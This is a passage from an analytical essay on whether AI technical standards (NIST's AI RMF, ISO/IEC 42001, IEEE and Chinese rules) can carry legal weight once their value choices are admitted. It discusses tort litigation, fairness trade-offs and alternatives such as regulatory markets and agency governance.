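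Participation and access are better than in Europe in some respects. NIST consulted the public on the AI RMF, and anyone can read it for free, whereas ISO sells its standard. But the text is hard to challenge or change. The framework itself is not binding, so a lawsuit against NIST would probably be hard to win. A Texan who objects to it can write to NIST or ask state legislators to remove the reference to it from state law, but neither has to agree.

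State legislators may also lose control of what they have endorsed. If a statute accepts whatever version of the AI RMF is current, a revision ordered by the White House could change a defence under state law without a state vote. An international framework raises the same problem, and the bodies that revise it are even further removed from the state legislature. The ISO and IEC committee responsible for AI has 51 participating national members, and its membership list includes delegations from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The European Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests another reason for caution, since a company could earn a defence in one jurisdiction by following a standard that another has judged unsuitable for protecting people's rights.

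### Standards in front of a jury

Companies cannot count on the same protection when an injured person sues. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined 107 American cases that they found on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked by hand for substantive discussion of industry standards. They do not claim the sample is comprehensive. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft two parts of the article, which Hurwitz then revised. At least one footnote merges the names of two unrelated cases, so lawyers should check the citations before relying on them.

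Their main finding is that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case, and non-compliance seldom does by itself. In negligence cases, where the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, courts usually treat a standard as evidence of which precautions were known and practical. The principle goes back at least to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held that an industry's custom does not settle what care requires, because the whole industry may be too slow to adopt new precautions.

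Product liability law varies more. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that manufacturers cannot use compliance with industry standards to show that a design is safe under that state's strict liability rules. The court wanted the jury to judge the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. Other courts admit such evidence but let the jury decide how much it proves. Compliance is a strong defense mainly where a legislature has made it one, as Michigan did for drugs approved by the federal regulator.

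Fryc takes a stronger view, arguing that voluntary frameworks are becoming "de facto legal requirements" and that following them can decide most strict liability cases. Hurwitz and Lu's survey gives little support to the second claim. Fryc's own examples also include manufacturers that followed industry standards and still faced punitive damages because they had resisted safer designs or failed to warn of a known danger. It seems that ignoring a well-known framework is risky, but that following one doesn't guarantee protection from liability.

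None of this is established for AI. Most of the surveyed cases concern physical products such as ladders, forklifts and cars, for which engineers had years of accident reports to learn from. AI standards are emerging before a comparable record exists. Early settlements may also delay precedents. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had settled *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a prominent lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot.

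Still, an injured person can argue publicly at trial that a standard was inadequate and have someone rule on it, a chance the European Parliament and the Texas voter lack. In a 2021 Texas case, Toyota had a statutory presumption in its favour because it met federal safety standards, but the court allowed the plaintiffs to rebut it with evidence that a standard did not adequately protect the public. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court even considered evidence about who had sat on the committee that wrote a voluntary standard, and whether they represented a broad cross-section of interests.

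But this scrutiny comes only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue. A claimant who lost a month's benefits to a wrong flag may never find a lawyer to take the case. Even if a claimant wins compensation from one company, the committee can leave its standard unchanged.

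## Whether standards can govern AI once their politics is admitted

In the last step of *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman warns that recognising the value choices in standards "may" make them less useful as soft law. Whether this happens depends on why people follow standards.

### Coordination and trade-offs

Some standards are useful simply because everyone follows the same one. Suppose two companies make devices that must exchange data, and either company's format would do. If both use the same format, the company that designed it earns 10 and the other earns 8. If they use different formats, the devices don't work together and both companies earn nothing. Even if the company earning 8 discovered that its rival had filled the standards committee with friends, it would still earn 8 by keeping the rival's format and nothing by switching to its own.

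A standard that settles a trade-off between groups of people works differently. Suppose a city requires its fraud tools to have equal precision across groups because it believes experts have identified the right measure of fairness. It then learns that the committee could just as well have chosen equal false positive rates, and that most members worked for companies selling fraud tools. The city can change the measure without making its software incompatible with anyone else's. It adopted the standard mainly because it trusted the experts' answer, and it now has much less reason to trust it.

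Solow-Niederman's warning is therefore strong when a standard makes trade-offs and weak when it only coordinates. Many AI standards do both. A common format for describing training data would save buyers from learning a new one for each supplier, but someone has to decide how much developers must reveal. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) reports that the AI company xAI has challenged a Californian disclosure law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. Agreeing on a format would not resolve that dispute over disclosure.

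The need for coordination is also a weaker reason to accept AI standards than internet standards. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that the internet needs common protocols to work at all, whereas a company can build an AI system for one country's requirements without affecting systems elsewhere. The company might still accept a fairness measure it considers arbitrary, because a shared standard saves it from building several versions, but the people the system assesses don't have that reason to accept the measure.

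The law can give companies another reason to follow a recognised standard, such as the EU's presumption of conformity or a defence under Texas law, even if they don't consider the standard neutral. Legislators would then have to explain why they had given legal effect to a committee's value choices.

Solow-Niederman is right to say only that recognizing that standards are political "may" do damage. People follow many rules that nobody considers neutral. A speed limit trades safety against journey times, and a driver who would have set it higher still has reason to obey it, partly because the police enforce it and partly because a public authority set it. Standards could govern AI in the same way, but they would need a source of authority besides a claim to have found the best answer.

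### Keeping values out of standards

Some people deny that standards have politics. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards*, a polemic from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, attacks the European Commission's power to write "common specifications" when standards bodies are late or the Commission finds their work unsatisfactory. The EU argues that writing its own standards promotes European values. ITIF replies that "values are not built into standards" and that the EU already imposes its values through regulation.

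ITIF's main example is Wi-Fi. It is right that companies would waste money adapting their products and trade would suffer if every country had its own version, but this is a case of coordination. ITIF also undermines its own claim by accusing the EU of writing local standards to give European companies an advantage. If the content of a standard can favour European companies over foreign ones, it can presumably favour one group of citizens over another.

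A more defensible version of ITIF's position is that legislators should choose the values and standards bodies should only work out how to measure them. This would be a good division of labour if legislators were specific enough, but a law that merely forbids discrimination leaves the standards body to choose the fairness measure.

China's rules on generative AI show how specific a standard can become once a government has settled the values. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark describe the 2024 requirements. Developers must keep at least 2,000 questions for checking what a model generates, along with at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

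The underlying Chinese regulation openly requires adherence to "core socialist values", so the test can work without anyone believing it is neutral. But it works because the state can enforce it, which makes it poor evidence that voluntary standards would still work if their politics were admitted as openly. Chinese citizens also cannot vote out the people who decided what a model must refuse.

American standards often lack this kind of detail, and Choi, a professor of law and computer science, offers an explanation in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that has little to do with politics. Choi argues that NIST's risk management frameworks avoid the metrics and outcomes that a real standard needs. For example, the advice on newly discovered weaknesses in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers organisations to controls under which each decides which metrics to use, how often to check them and how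 quickly to respond. An organisation can change nothing and still call itself a user of the framework. Choi finds the same pattern in the AI RMF, and notes that NIST never settles whose trust a "trustworthy" system has to earn.

Choi traces this caution to NIST's earlier failures. In 1965, Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. It did well with narrow subjects such as data formats, geographical codes and encryption, but badly with broad ones, such as how to document or test software, because projects varied too much and experts disagreed about what worked. It also invested heavily in standards for COBOL, but programmers preferred newer languages such as C. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards.

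This history suggests that standards can disappoint for technical as well as political reasons. Even a committee with no political disagreements would struggle if nobody knew which testing methods made software safer. On Choi's account, admitting politics could also do only limited damage to the AI RMF, because NIST never presented it as a "single, best formula" and it has little of that kind of authority to lose.

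Choi thinks NIST might have more success with AI than with ordinary software, because AI's core methods are highly mathematical, relatively few people have the skills to use them, and NIST could certify standardised datasets for testing. This would help with accuracy, where the difficulty is often measurement, but much less with choosing between fairness measures.

### Relying on committees and markets

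Mueller and Yoo accept that standards contain value choices, citing Solow-Niederman's essay. They agree, for instance, that a bias benchmark involves a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They still consider private consensus standards the best "second-best" option, because the realistic alternatives have serious flaws of their own.

Governments struggle to hire experts when new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in industry. Legislation also goes out of date quickly. The EU had to rework its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power, and several commentators concluded that the bill's threshold would already have been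 obsolete.

Mueller and Yoo think careful institutional design can control industry capture. They imagine a standards body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a draft. The other 85% could still declare a consensus, provided they had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. A rule requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent this.

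Such a rule would give civil society a veto, but it would give industry one too. If the groups could not agree on a fairness measure, there would be no standard, and companies could carry on as before. Wider participation also slows standard-setting, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, and speed is one of their main reasons for preferring private standards to legislation.

They also rely on competition between standards. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Buyers could notice the difference and choose Wi-Fi. But the buyer of a fraud tool is the benefits office, and a wrongly flagged claimant can't take their claim to another office with a fairer tool.

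Mueller and Yoo recognise that companies may gain little from adopting standards on bias, at least in the short term. They expect existing discrimination law and the threat of new regulation to give companies a reason to adopt them. That threat has since become less convincing in some places. Yoo describes governments shifting their attention from AI's harms to its economic benefits. Australia has shelved its plan for mandatory guardrails, and its Productivity Commission wants AI-specific regulation to be "a last resort". Some US states have moved in the opposite direction, but a company that sells mainly in Australia has less reason to fear new regulation.

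Yoo's later proposal answers one part of Solow-Niederman's argument quite well. He expects each industry to develop its own standards, perhaps with a shared core, so no single formula would have to fit every context. He cites an automated driving standard from the engineering association IEEE, which covers seven common driving scenarios rather than AI safety in general. It lists 23 attributes that inspectors can verify and six more that only real-world use can demonstrate.

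Specialised standards still involve trade-offs within an industry. Yoo says a standard must state how much risk the upstream provider, such as the developer of the underlying model, considers acceptable. Companies building on the model can then decide whether to accept that risk. The people affected by the finished product do not take part in either decision.

Yoo also endorses comparing AI with the realistic alternative, such as a competent human driver, instead of with a world without accidents. This helps avoid rejecting tools that would prevent harm overall, but it is less helpful when a tool changes who suffers the harm. Suppose that, in the earlier two-group example, human investigators wrongly flag 180 claimants in each group, while the tool wrongly flags 200 in the first group and 100 in the second. The total falls from 360 to 300, but blameless claimants in the first group face a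 higher risk than before. The comparison cannot show whether the lower total justifies that added risk.

### Giving the choice to someone else

Hadfield and Clark object to private bodies making these choices at all, so they don't think more open committees would solve the problem. They propose regulatory markets, in which a government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators that could show they achieved them, and require companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, such as software that continually samples and audits a bank's transactions. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system could regulate.

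In principle, the government would make the value choice and answer to voters for it. The private regulators would answer to the government, which would audit their results, but they would also have to attract companies as customers. Much would depend on how precisely the government described the outcome it wanted. Hadfield and Clark allow for general principles, such as a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on protected groups. One regulator might test for this by comparing precision and another by comparing false positive rates. Companies could then make the value choice themselves by hiring whichever regulator suited their product.

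A government could prevent this by specifying the fairness measure in the licence. It would then have to make the decision it had hoped to leave to standards bodies. Ministers would find this uncomfortable, but voters would know who was responsible.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, would give the leading role to existing public agencies. Under their "governance-by-design" approach, agencies would keep authority over AI in their own fields, hire more technical experts and involve affected people throughout a system's development and use. Where possible, designers would leave the values in the technology open to change. A benefits agency would therefore choose the fairness measure for its own fraud tool and have to defend the choice to the public and legislators.

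Mulligan and Bamberger draw their examples from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan was a senior technology official. They describe the resulting model as durable, but the Trump administration rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. Because voters had changed the government, the rescission was a form of accountability, but it does not suggest that the model is durable.

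Choi doubts that central agencies can succeed where experts disagree. The US Department of Defense once required its software projects to use Ada, a programming language it had developed, but many projects ignored or evaded the rule. The Food and Drug Administration has struggled for nearly four decades to define software standards for medical devices. These are good reasons to doubt agencies on technical questions. But choosing between two fairness measures mainly requires the authority to decide and a reason that can be defended in public, and an agency has a clear advantage over a committee of company employees in both.

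Legislators can also set substantive limits themselves, as the EU did when it banned most uses of biometrics to infer characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. Voters can remove legislators for such choices. A ban suits practices that a society wants to exclude altogether, but is a clumsy way to decide how many false alarms a hospital should accept to avoid missing one sick patient.

The remaining option is to leave more of these decisions to courts. Hadfield and Clark point out that judges, juries and specialised regulators already decide what counts as discrimination elsewhere in the economy, using statistics as only part of the evidence. Choi adds that an agency working case by case may have no advantage over a court. A judge can decide one dispute without a formula for every context, must usually give reasons, and faces review on appeal. But the benefits office needs a fairness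 measure before it flags any claims, and a court may not rule on that measure for years.
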